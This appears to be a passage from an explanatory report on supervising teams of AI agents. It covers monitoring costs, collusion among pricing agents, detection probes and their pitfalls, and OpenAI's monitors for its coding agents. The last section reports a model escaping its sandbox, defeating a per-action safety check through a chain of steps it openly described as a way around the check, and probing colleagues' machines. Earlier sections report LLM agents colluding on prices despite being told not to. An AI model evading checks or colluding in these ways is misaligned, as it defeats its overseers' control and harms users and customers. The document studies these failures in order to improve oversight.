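The cost also depends on how often the manager reads. Suppose five agents take 20 steps each and every step produces 5,000 tokens, which comes to 500,000 tokens, close to Smolagent's average on GAIA. Reading each step once means reading another 500,000. But a supervisor that wants to compare each new step with everything before it, and rereads the whole history every time, has to get through

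5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25,250,000 tokens.

With ten agents, a single reading costs twice as much and rereading after every step about four times as much. Providers can charge less for repeated text, but the supervisor still has to find the relevant detail in it.

Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will eventually let a manager observe everything. They reply that much of what a model computes never appears in readable form, and that monitoring would still take a lot of work even if it did. The second reply is more persuasive for today's teams, because a manager that worked through all its subordinates' material would repeat much of their work.

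Economic theory offers ways to deal with hidden actions. In the paper's example, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard, but can see how much gold the miner finds. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433 without monitoring.

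It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Rauba and colleagues admit that a "contract" with one is hard to define, and they argue for a research programme without testing it. The closest equivalent may be training agents on their results, which works only as well as someone can judge those results.

They also maintain that unequal information causes no trouble by itself as long as everyone shares the same goal and reports truthfully, but the pallet example suggests otherwise. All the agents shared the goal of finding the right total and none reported anything false, but the search agent had no information that the currency mattered. A supervisor is useful even in a team with no conflict of interest, which is the kind of team Lin and colleagues had in mind.

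### How large a team to supervise

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) calculates how the size of a team should depend on how accurately someone can measure its work.

In the model, n identical agents each choose an effort e, at a cost of ½ce². The designer can't see any agent's effort, only a noisy measure of the total. The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², where G grows faster than in proportion to n, so a team of 20 is more than twice as hard to measure as a team of 10. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus b for every unit of measured output. The agents dislike unpredictable pay, to a degree r, and the designer has to compensate them for it. If a unit of output is worth q, the best bonus is

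b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

With a team of fixed size, noisier measurement leads to a smaller bonus and less effort. A designer who can also change the team's size will respond to the noise by making the team smaller, which makes it easier to measure. Ray proves that the bonus then falls by less than it would with a fixed team. If G is a power of n, such as n², the smaller team exactly offsets the added noise, and the best bonus stays the same however noisy the measurement is.

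For example, let G(n) = n², q = c = 1 and rσ² = 0.01. The best team has 10 agents and a bonus of one half, for a profit of 2.5. If the noise variance then quadruples and the designer keeps all 10 agents, the bonus drops to one fifth and the profit to 1. If the designer instead cuts the team to 5 agents, the bonus can stay at one half and the profit is 1.25.

Ray then adds a supervisory agent that can spend resources m, at a cost of k per unit, to divide the variance by m. The designer can't observe this effort either, so the supervisor also receives a bonus tied to the team's measured output. The supervisor is also averse to unpredictable pay, which gives it a reason to make the measurement more precise, and this benefits the workers too. The next table continues the example with k at 0.25, and the workers' bonus is again about one half throughout.

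| Noise | Best team without supervisor | Profit | Best team with supervisor | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 agents | 2.5 | 25 agents | 3.1 |
| Four times the variance | 5 agents | 1.25 | 6 agents | 0.8 |

At the original noise level, the supervisor is worth its cost because it makes a much larger team manageable. When measurement gets worse, the supervisor here is no longer worth its cost. Ray finds that, for a team of fixed size, a supervisor is worth hiring at intermediate levels of noise. If measurement is already precise, the supervisor can improve it only a little, and if measurement is very poor, the supervisor costs too much to motivate.

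Ray also suggests interpreting r as a preference for safety. Raising r leads to smaller teams and, more surprisingly, less monitoring, because smaller teams need less of it.

These results concern agents that respond to pay, and Ray illustrates them with numerical simulations, not working language models. The model's supervisor only makes one total more precise. It never compares two agents' records, the sort of check that would catch the currency mistake. Experiments give some support to the general warning about size, though for a different reason. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) reports that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that teams work best within a certain range of sizes, and that in larger teams, depending on the task, agents can split into camps over the same evidence.

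### Raw records, summaries and alerts

A designer who cannot shrink the team can still decide how much of its work reaches the supervisor. The main options are the raw records of every step, summaries of them, or only alerts from a program that applies fixed rules. Lin and colleagues' system uses all three. Its program checks the raw records, and its language model receives mostly summaries, and only after an alert. Lin and colleagues did not test the options against one another, so the comparison below is based on how each one works.

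The costs are for the team of five agents over 100 steps, with a supervisor that reviews the whole history after each step. The assumed summary length is 100 tokens, and the assumed alert rate is one step in ten.

| View | What it preserves | What it costs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Everything the agents wrote or received, including details nobody thought to ask about | About 25 million tokens | Anything the agents never wrote down |
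| Summaries | The order of events and the main results | About 1 million tokens, half of them to write the summaries | Whatever the summariser considered unimportant |
| Alerts only | The fact that a known type of problem occurred, and when | A few thousand tokens at most, plus the program | The surrounding events, and every problem without a rule |

The raw records give the supervisor both the euro sign and the dollar rule, provided they include each agent's instructions. A summary may omit either one, depending on who writes it. The search agent had no indication that the currency mattered, so its own summary would probably leave it out. A separate summariser that is given the dollar rule is more likely to keep the currency.

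Details that look like clutter can matter to agents. Lin and colleagues found that agents relied on the formatting of web pages and on signs that a text had been cut off, and did worse when the supervisor removed too much of this. For example, if a tool returns the first 50 rows of a table and a note that more follow, a summary that omits the note makes the 50 rows look like the complete table.

Alerts need the fewest resources and are usually the fastest option, since a program can raise one as soon as the step is over. But when no alert arrives, the supervisor can't tell whether all is well or something has gone wrong that no rule covers. The pallet mistake would produce no alert unless someone had thought to write a rule about missing currencies, though that rule is easy to write after the first such mistake.

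A team can combine these options by storing its raw records, letting the supervisor work from alerts and summaries, and having it open the records when something looks odd. Some mistakes won't look odd, so it makes sense to check some handovers at random too. Reading 5% of them gives a 5% chance of examining any particular mistake, but if the same mistake happens 50 times, the chance of examining it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to discover which rules are missing, though they are unlikely to stop a serious error that happens only once.

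### Information available and information used

Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that monitors built on language models often did better with less information. Reading the raw records may therefore not always be best, even for a supervisor with an unlimited budget, although the table might suggest otherwise.

This is consistent with Mahran's lemma, which implies that a summary cannot separate situations that the raw records do not separate. The lemma sets an upper limit on what any reader could detect from the available information, but a particular reader's detection depends on the information it uses. An ideal reader loses nothing by receiving more text, because it can ignore the irrelevant parts, whereas a real language model may overlook a euro sign among 500,000 tokens and notice it at once in a ten-line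 report.

Shortening what the supervisor sees can therefore lower the best performance it could achieve while bringing its actual performance closer to that limit. Whether this helps depends on what the summariser leaves out.

When a supervisor misses a problem, its designer can find out whether it lacked the necessary information or failed to use it. One way is to show the supervisor the same material again and point to the relevant lines. If it now recognises the problem, the information was available, so a shorter view, a better question or a more capable model may help. If there are no relevant lines to point to, the designer has to widen the view. In the pallet case, a supervisor that receives only "840" and "$42,000" needs the carrier's web page, and a better model would not make up for its absence.

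## Screening groups of AI agents for collusion

The agents in a team have the same employer, so one supervisor can read all their records. Agents that work for rival companies usually have no common supervisor, but they too can cause harm together while each does its own job well. The best-known case is collusion, which Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe as a coordinated departure from the rules by several actors who gain at the expense of others.

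Suppose two online sellers, A and B, offer the same lamp. Each has an AI agent that sets the price every morning, at €10 on half of the days and €12 on the other half. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, so they pay €12 only when both sellers charge it.

| How the agents choose | Days A charges €12 | Days B charges €12 | Days both charge €12 | Average price customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
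| Independently | 50% | 50% | 25% | €10.50 |
| Always the same price | 50% | 50% | 50% | €11.00 |

If a lamp costs the sellers €9, matching prices raise their combined profit per lamp from €1.50 to €2. But each seller's price record looks the same in both rows, so an auditor has to compare A's record with B's day by day to see the difference.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) defines a "price-level test" as any test that compares one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark. Such a test can't detect collusion that appears only in how the agents' choices depend on each other. According to the paper, all the detection methods its authors know of in research on algorithmic collusion are price-level tests.

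More often, collusion raises the prices themselves. Each agent may learn that rivals match any price cut and often follow a price rise, so it stops undercutting them. Economists call this tacit collusion, because nobody has made an agreement. Each price looks reasonable compared with the others, although all of them are too high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

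Agents built on language models can also collude in simulated markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude tacitly even when instructed not to. Reading one agent's chain of thought may not reveal the collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5's written reasoning closely matched how it set prices, while its prices stayed above the competitive level. An agent can truthfully write that it should hold its price because its rival would match a cut, and any seller might reason the same way.

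### Overseers for a market

Idowu and colleagues surveyed how authorities fight human cartels and looked for equivalents for AI agents. One is an overseer agent that watches the others and has no stake in their profits. It can apply statistical tests to outcomes such as prices, bids and resource use to look for suspiciously stable coordination. It can also monitor communications, including messages, tool inputs and what agents write to shared memory.

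Monitoring outcomes can reveal tacit collusion, but only after customers have started paying higher prices. Monitoring the agents' communications could reveal a plan before they act on it, but could miss tacit collusion, which may involve no messages.

The overseer's response should depend on how strong the evidence is. Idowu and colleagues suggest closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restrictions on communication after a stronger one and penalties only when confidence is high. Auditors can reconstruct a suspicious group's full history, replay it under different conditions and check whether the agents still coordinate when they can't communicate. Some audits should be random, so they also cover groups that raised no alarm.

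Delaying the information that agents get about each other can help the overseer. A cartel lasts only if its members can tell when one of them undercuts the rest. Idowu and colleagues therefore propose that a platform give agents only delayed or combined information about their rivals, while the overseer keeps the detailed records. They did not test their proposals.

*Risks and Controls* assigns monitoring for collusion to the marketplace, because a company whose agent colludes usually profits from it and has little reason to look for the problem or report it. The marketplace's rules must therefore require every participant to share its monitoring records. The marketplace can then search for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce each other, and correlated changes in supply or demand among participants that are supposed to be independent.

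Such a pattern can trigger a circuit breaker, an automatic pause or limit like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. In the report's retail example, the marketplace suspends the agents whose price rises match. For markets that agents might destabilise, the report also proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, which would give a supervisor time to intervene before a harmful price reaches customers. If the monitor raises a false alarm, though, the circuit breaker stops honest sellers from trading.

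### Adding weak signals together

A supervisor can sometimes detect a colluding group from signals too weak to reveal any one member. Suppose it measures the difference between each agent's price and the price expected from the seller's costs. For honest agents, this signal has an average of 0 and, in suitable units, a standard deviation of 1. Collusion raises every agent's average by δ.

The supervisor adds up the signals of n agents. Collusion raises the sum by nδ, but the noise in the sum also grows. Each signal contributes a variance of 1. If the noise in any two signals has a correlation of ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further ρ:

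variance of the sum = n + n(n − 1)ρ.

Dividing the shift by the square root of this variance gives its size in standard deviations:

d = nδ / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ) = δ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With δ = 0.2 and 100 independent agents, d is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces d to 2/√10.9, or about 0.6. The next table also shows how often the supervisor would detect collusion with normally distributed noise and a 1% false alarm rate.

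| Agents | Shift, independent noise | Detected | Shift, correlation of 0.1 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 4.5% | 0.46 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 37% | 0.61 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | over 99.9% | 0.63 | 4.5% |

The shift grows without limit as the supervisor adds agents if their noise is independent, but if the noise is correlated, the shift never exceeds δ/√ρ, which is 0.63 here. A thousand agents with correlated noise therefore give the supervisor no more information than ten with independent noise.

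Shared noise has ordinary causes, such as a rise in wholesale prices or a public holiday. If one measurable cause explains all the correlation, the supervisor can subtract its effect from each signal. In the example with 100 agents, this brings the shift back up to 2/√0.9, or about 2.1. If wholesale prices are that cause, measuring them would help the supervisor more than getting records from another 900 sellers.

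A simple sum also works badly if only a few members collude. If 10 of the 100 independent agents collude, the sum shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. A supervisor that knew which ten to add up would see a shift of 0.63 standard deviations. Without knowing, it could try every set of ten, but with so many sets, some will look suspicious by chance, so it would have to raise its alarm threshold.

### When real collusion is rare

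Even a monitor that seems accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 group in 1,000 colludes, and the monitor catches 90% of these groups and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 groups, 100 collude and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest groups. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

In general, if a share p of groups collude, the monitor catches a share t of them and the false-alarm rate is f, then

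share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Catching every colluding group would raise this share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. So when the problem is rare, designers of monitors should usually reduce false alarms first.

Someone also has to review the alarms. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false, and routinely miss the important ones. They favour light checks on everything and resource-intensive checks on what the light ones flag. Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing cost of one of its safety filters from 23% of the cost of running the model to about 1%.

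A second check can also remove false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both checks flag 81 colluding groups and about 10 honest ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms are real. However, the supervisor now misses 19 colluding groups instead of 10. The second check also helps much less if the same innocent holiday price rise triggers both.

### Testing monitors on committees of agents

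In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested whether monitors can tell colluding groups from honest groups that resemble them. In their main task, committees of three to eight agents, all running on the language model Qwen3-14B, discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence favoured. In some runs, certain agents received secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option. If two or more agents received these instructions, they could also exchange private messages.

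The monitors had access to every public message but not to the briefs or private messages, and they did not know how many agents were colluding. Some monitors could also use the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A simple classifier called a probe uses these numbers to score each agent.

Mohsin and Rahman ran 1,000 collusion attempts, of which 412 succeeded, and compared them with 1,900 honest runs. These included 700 ordinary committees and four kinds of look-alike:

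- Some agents coordinated in private for an honest reason, such as making sure the committee examined all the evidence.
- Some received the collusion brief, together with a note that they had decided against it, and refused to take part.
- Some openly said that the target would suit their own department.
- In some committees, the chair announced that budgets and deadlines favoured the target.

A supervisor that treats private messages or support for the target as proof of collusion would raise false alarms on these groups.

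The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Earlier research reported values close to 1 for activation probes, but Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls in how researchers evaluate such monitors.

#### Scoring after the vote

The paper defines a successful collusion attempt as one in which every colluder votes for the target. A monitor that runs after the vote can therefore find successful attempts by looking at the votes. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without examining anything else, but it cannot detect collusion before the vote.

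Two language models read the public discussion and judged each agent. Both scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A supervisor that has to stop the committee from making a bad decision must act before the vote, so only the 0.67 applies to it. The next table shows results from before the vote for all attempts, including failed ones. Its last column applies the formula for rare collusion.

| Monitor, before the vote | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC | Real alarms if 1 group in 1,000 colludes |
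|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% | 0.78 | 0.6% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 20% | 0.68 | 2.0% |
| Better of the two language-model judges | 25% | 0.67 | 2.4% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 0.91 | 4.3% |
| Probe trained with look-alike groups | 86% | 0.99 | 7.9% |

The first and last rows use the same activations. The two probes differ in which groups they learned to tell apart.

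#### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. The probe trained by the published method could not distinguish colluders from agents that were told to collude but refused (AUROC 0.46). A second detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from a published description, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

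A probe trained with the look-alikes separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief and the private messages from the text the model had processed and scored the same public messages again. With the brief in place, the probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

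The drop to 0.61 may exaggerate the problem, because the probe had not been trained on activations from such agents without a brief. In repeat tests with two other models and with a committee that reviewed code, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, though the brief still accounted for most of the signal.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision to collude itself by giving agents the same brief and letting them choose whether to collude. About a quarter refused. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused still had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers after the brief was gone, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. As a monitor, the probe caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms were on honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

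A live version of the monitor caught 93% of attempts during the discussion at a 1% false-alarm rate, usually in the same round that the brief arrived. It caught them early because it detected the instruction, before the agent had done anything. An early warning may therefore justify a closer look at who sent the instruction, but penalising every agent that received one would also punish those that were going to refuse.

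Detecting an instruction is most useful when the supervisor can't read it, for instance because an attacker inserted it. An agent may also have acquired a goal in training, with no instruction to detect. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents, and the probe trained with look-alikes separated them from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995. At its old alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm in a new setting. The decision probe flagged none of these honest runs but caught only 14% of the runs with the hidden goal.

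#### Comparing probes with readers of a nearly empty record

In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A monitor that tracks only which option each agent supports has no evidence of collusion in these cases. Mohsin and Rahman built the best such monitor they could, and it caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. They conclude that a probe outperforms monitors that read text mostly because the public record lacks the evidence, not because those monitors read it poorly.

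Monitoring text can catch more than 5% of attempts, though. From the same public messages, the word-counting classifier caught 20% and the better language-model judge caught 25%, so the messages must contain clues beyond the positions that agents take. Both monitors still missed at least three quarters of the attempts.

The experiments are also limited because one person wrote all the scenarios, and the colluders acted on instructions or on a goal derived from instructed examples. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to other researchers' records of collusion that arose without instructions, it did no better than guessing. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 on the same records because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

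### Records split between organisations

These probes need the activations of every agent, which only the organisation running the model can record. Rival sellers run their agents on separate systems, often using models they access over the internet and can't inspect. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem at a bank that uses agents to check new clients. Even if the bank can afford to record every step, several companies hold the data and do not share them.

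Each organisation therefore has only a partial view. In the lamp example, a supervisor who saw A's prices but not B's would have no evidence of collusion.

Organisations need more than permission to join their records. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format that shows which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start. *Risks and Controls* adds that the organisations need shared identities for agents and a log that nobody can alter without being detected. Each organisation would sign its own entries so that it couldn't later deny making them, though a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true. No authority can require these measures on the open internet.

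The supervisor should receive the records without the other sellers seeing them. Idowu and colleagues note that detailed market data can help companies check that their rivals are keeping prices high, so a badly designed sharing scheme could strengthen the collusion it was meant to expose.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, asks what an outside monitor can achieve with only messages, tool calls and timing. The answer depends on how much collusion changes the observable behaviour. Let ε be the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If the monitor allows a false-alarm rate of α, then

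share of colluding groups caught ≤ α + √(ε/2).

The proof starts with the set of possible records for which the monitor raises an alarm. This set has probability α under honest behaviour, and its probability under collusion can be higher by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is at most √(ε/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

If ε is 0.005 and α is 1%, no outside monitor can catch more than 6% of colluding groups. As ε approaches zero, the best possible monitor becomes no better than raising alarms at random. The formula gives only an upper limit, and real monitors may do much worse. For a single agent whose signal shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, the limit is 11%, but the best test has a detection rate of 1.7%.

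Ghanem extends the limit to a monitor that sees only a fraction c of the colluders' messages. If every message adds separate evidence, ε shrinks to cε. If the monitor sees a quarter of the messages, the limit in the example falls from 6% to 3.5%. The rule fails if messages repeat the same evidence, because one message may then reveal as much as all of them.

Evidence can also build up over time. If the agents behave the same way in 100 independent rounds, ε rises from 0.005 to 0.5 and the limit rises from 6% to 51%. The supervisor can combine this evidence only if it recognises the same agents across sessions, which is another reason for shared identities. Waiting for more rounds also delays detection.

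The mathematics is standard, but Ghanem has not yet tested the proposed detector. The paper labels the numbers in its results tables as placeholders, so they are not evidence of how well outside monitoring works.

### Honest sellers also move together

Similar prices are weak evidence of collusion. All the lamp sellers in a city may raise their prices on the same day because copper has become more expensive. They may also use the same language model and so react to news in the same way. A marketplace that suspends sellers for charging similar prices will punish honest companies. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that even prices above the competitive level sometimes arise without sophisticated coordination, because learning algorithms have not explored enough alternatives.

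A supervisor can measure the causes that affect all sellers' prices and subtract their effects. It can also look for events that affect only one seller. If seller A's supplier raises its price and seller B's does not, B has less reason to follow A's price increase. B may still raise its price a little without colluding, because A has become a weaker competitor, so the supervisor needs an estimate of how large an increase is normal. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that for new uses of AI, nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like.

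More data does not always reveal collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* examined 24 days of records from a market connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum and found that detection was limited mainly by how much honest participants differ in their dependence on each other. Suppose the price correlations of honest pairs range from 0 to 0.3, and a colluding pair has a correlation of 0.25. With daily records, a supervisor could estimate that correlation to within about 0.2 after a month and 0.05 after a year. Even the more precise estimate would not show that the pair was colluding, because an honest pair could have the same correlation.

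Another objection is that the law generally allows companies to follow each other's prices if they have made no agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* replies that the law tolerates this because people find tacit collusion difficult to sustain, whereas AI agents may not. It proposes requiring agents to pass a behavioural test in simulated markets before they may set real prices. In a simulation, the testers know what customers would pay and can calculate the competitive price, which no one can do exactly in a real market. However, an agent may meet rivals and conditions in the real market that the test did not include.

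*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* finds that a conspiracy leaves the same trace in prices as one company lawfully trading under several names, so it estimates how many independent decision-makers a market contains instead of trying to establish intent. If ten lamp sellers' agents behave like two independent decision-makers, customers have less choice than the list of sellers suggests, whatever the reason. A marketplace could respond by admitting new sellers or encouraging the use of different models, without accusing anyone.

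## OpenAI's monitors for its own coding agents

A company that runs agents on its own models already holds all their records, whereas rival sellers would have to agree on a way to share theirs. The company can store everything an agent reads, writes and does, including its chain of thought, and have another model review it. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its staff use, including its own product, Codex. It has described its monitors several times since March 2026, and their design has changed as the agents have taken on longer tasks. Most of the evidence about how well the monitors work comes from OpenAI.

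### Reviewing finished work

The monitor that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. It looked for signs of misalignment, such as an agent acting against its user's intentions, and graded cases by severity. People then examined the more serious ones. The review took place within 30 minutes of an interaction's end.

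OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor had detected agents working around restrictions or trying to upload files to the public internet. It had detected no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

A model may be a poor monitor of agents that run on the same model, because it may share their faults. OpenAI therefore had several monitors, including older models, review each trajectory. Models from one company probably share much of their training, though, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

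OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, plus others that nobody had reported. This doesn't show how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed. Suppose agents cause 100 problems, 20 of them obvious and 80 subtle. If the monitor catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones, the monitor has flagged 100% of the employees' cases but only 60% of the problems. The employees' cases would give a fair estimate of the monitor's detection rate only if they were a random sample of all problems, and people mostly report what is easy to notice.

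### Longer tasks, later reviews

A review that starts when the work is finished gets slower as the work gets longer. Suppose an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful at the end of the first. Seven more hours pass before the session ends, and the review may take place up to half an hour after that. In general, if a session lasts L hours, an action happens at hour t and the review comes r hours after the end, the delay is

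L − t + r.

The next table assumes that the agent's actions are spread evenly over the session and that the review happens 30 minutes after the session ends.

| Length of session | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 3 days | 36.5 hours | 72.5 hours |

A faster monitor helps mainly with short sessions. If the review came 1 minute after the session ended instead of 30, the average delay for a ten-minute session would fall from 35 minutes to 6, but for an eight-hour session it would fall only from 4.5 hours to about 4. Most of the delay in a long session occurs before the agent finishes.

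The figures would be lower if "interaction" meant a single exchange between the user and the agent, since a long session may contain many exchanges. However, a long-running agent can spend hours on one request, and the exchange does not end during that time.

### Why checks on single actions failed

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when staff began using the model internally, it often kept trying to find a way past the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent is meant to work. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached those limits.

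In one case, a user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on a public site. It followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the user's, and after about an hour it got around the restrictions that should have stopped it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, but a safety check blocked its first attempt. It then obtained them through a series of steps that the check accepted one by one. It wrote openly, in both its chain of thought and its comments to the user, that the steps were meant to get around the check.

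Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These checks can fail even if their rules are sensible, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent copies a customer file to a shared folder. This is fine if the user asked for it, but it is a violation if the user said two hours earlier that the file must stay private. A supervisor can distinguish these cases only if it has the user's instruction as well as the copy command.

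OpenAI took the model offline internally and rebuilt its safeguards. The new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, turned the observed failures into new tests, and made it easier for users to inspect a session.

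The pause removes the long wait for the session to end and takes effect before anyone has looked at the evidence. But it also makes false alarms more disruptive. If the monitor pauses a session at midnight and the user sees the alert at eight, the agent has lost a night's work. The user may also judge too leniently because their own task is on hold.

A trajectory monitor works less well when the trajectory it receives is incomplete. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how the software that runs an agent loses evidence between calls to the model. When a long task no longer fits in the agent's context, this software summarizes the earlier part. In tests the paper cites, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. In the example above, the summary would probably omit the instruction to keep the file private. A monitor that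 reads only the summary and the latest steps would then have much the same limitations as a check on single actions. In the same tests, most constraints survived when the software extracted them before writing the summary and stored them separately.

Logs may also lack the information needed to check rules about past events. Shah and Kathrotia mention a study that replayed existing agent records through a monitor with such rules. The records rarely included the user's approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor couldn't check whether a user had approved an action beforehand. It could only flag types of action that are generally risky.

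### What the replay showed

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

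This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI calls the set of replayed situations small and gives neither its size nor any detection rates. If the monitor caught all of ten independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred cases, the limit would be 3%. The replays also don't reproduce the original incidents exactly, because the model may act differently each time and the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

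OpenAI had already used the observed failures to build its tests and strengthen its safeguards, so replaying them mainly shows that it had addressed those failures. New kinds of failure may be harder to catch. Replaying past failures also can't measure the rate of false alarms in ordinary work. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

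Nobody outside OpenAI graded the severity of the misses, and some of the grades are debatable. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, without a good reason, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. Both misses were minor in terms of damage, but that was partly luck, and they look more serious if severity means what the model was willing to do.

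*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing the details, but does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to escape their limits. thezvi argues that developers should use the incidents to find the underlying problem, and compares patching each one separately to sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI also changed the model's training, so it wasn't relying on the monitor alone. But the objection is fair to the extent that the new training targets the failures that the monitors or staff happened to notice.

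### How much does a small gap matter?

Even an excellent monitor can't detect anything in activity that never reaches it. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that small gaps in coverage become large ones over a long task. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which a system can act, and each action has an independent 1% chance of falling in the gap, the chance that the monitor sees all of n actions is

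0.99ⁿ.

If each action independently has a 99% chance of being monitored, the chance that all of them are monitored is about 37% for 100 actions and 0.004% for 1,000. McCann concludes that 99% coverage is inadequate for agents, which often perform hundreds or thousands of actions per task.

The arithmetic is correct, but the independence assumption rarely holds in practice. The 0.1% that OpenAI's monitoring missed in March came mainly from custom and local set-ups. The monitor covers every action of an agent in the standard set-up but may miss an agent in a custom or local one entirely. The next table compares independent misses with misses concentrated in whole sessions, assuming sessions of 100 actions and 99% overall coverage in both cases.

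| What the monitor sees of a session | Gaps fall on actions independently | Gaps fall on whole sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 37% of sessions | 99% of sessions |
| Some of the actions | 63% | None |
| Nothing | Practically none | 1% |

If gaps fall on whole sessions, McCann's figure greatly understates how often the monitor has a complete record. However, one session in a hundred would leave no evidence at all, which almost never happens if the gaps are independent. A coverage figure doesn't show which pattern applies, so a company that publishes one should also say where the gaps are.

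The unwatched sessions may also be riskier than average. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not active in them. Those evaluations may have been a small share of all traffic, but they gave agents hacking tasks. A coverage figure that weights every action equally can be high even when the activity that most needs watching is unmonitored.

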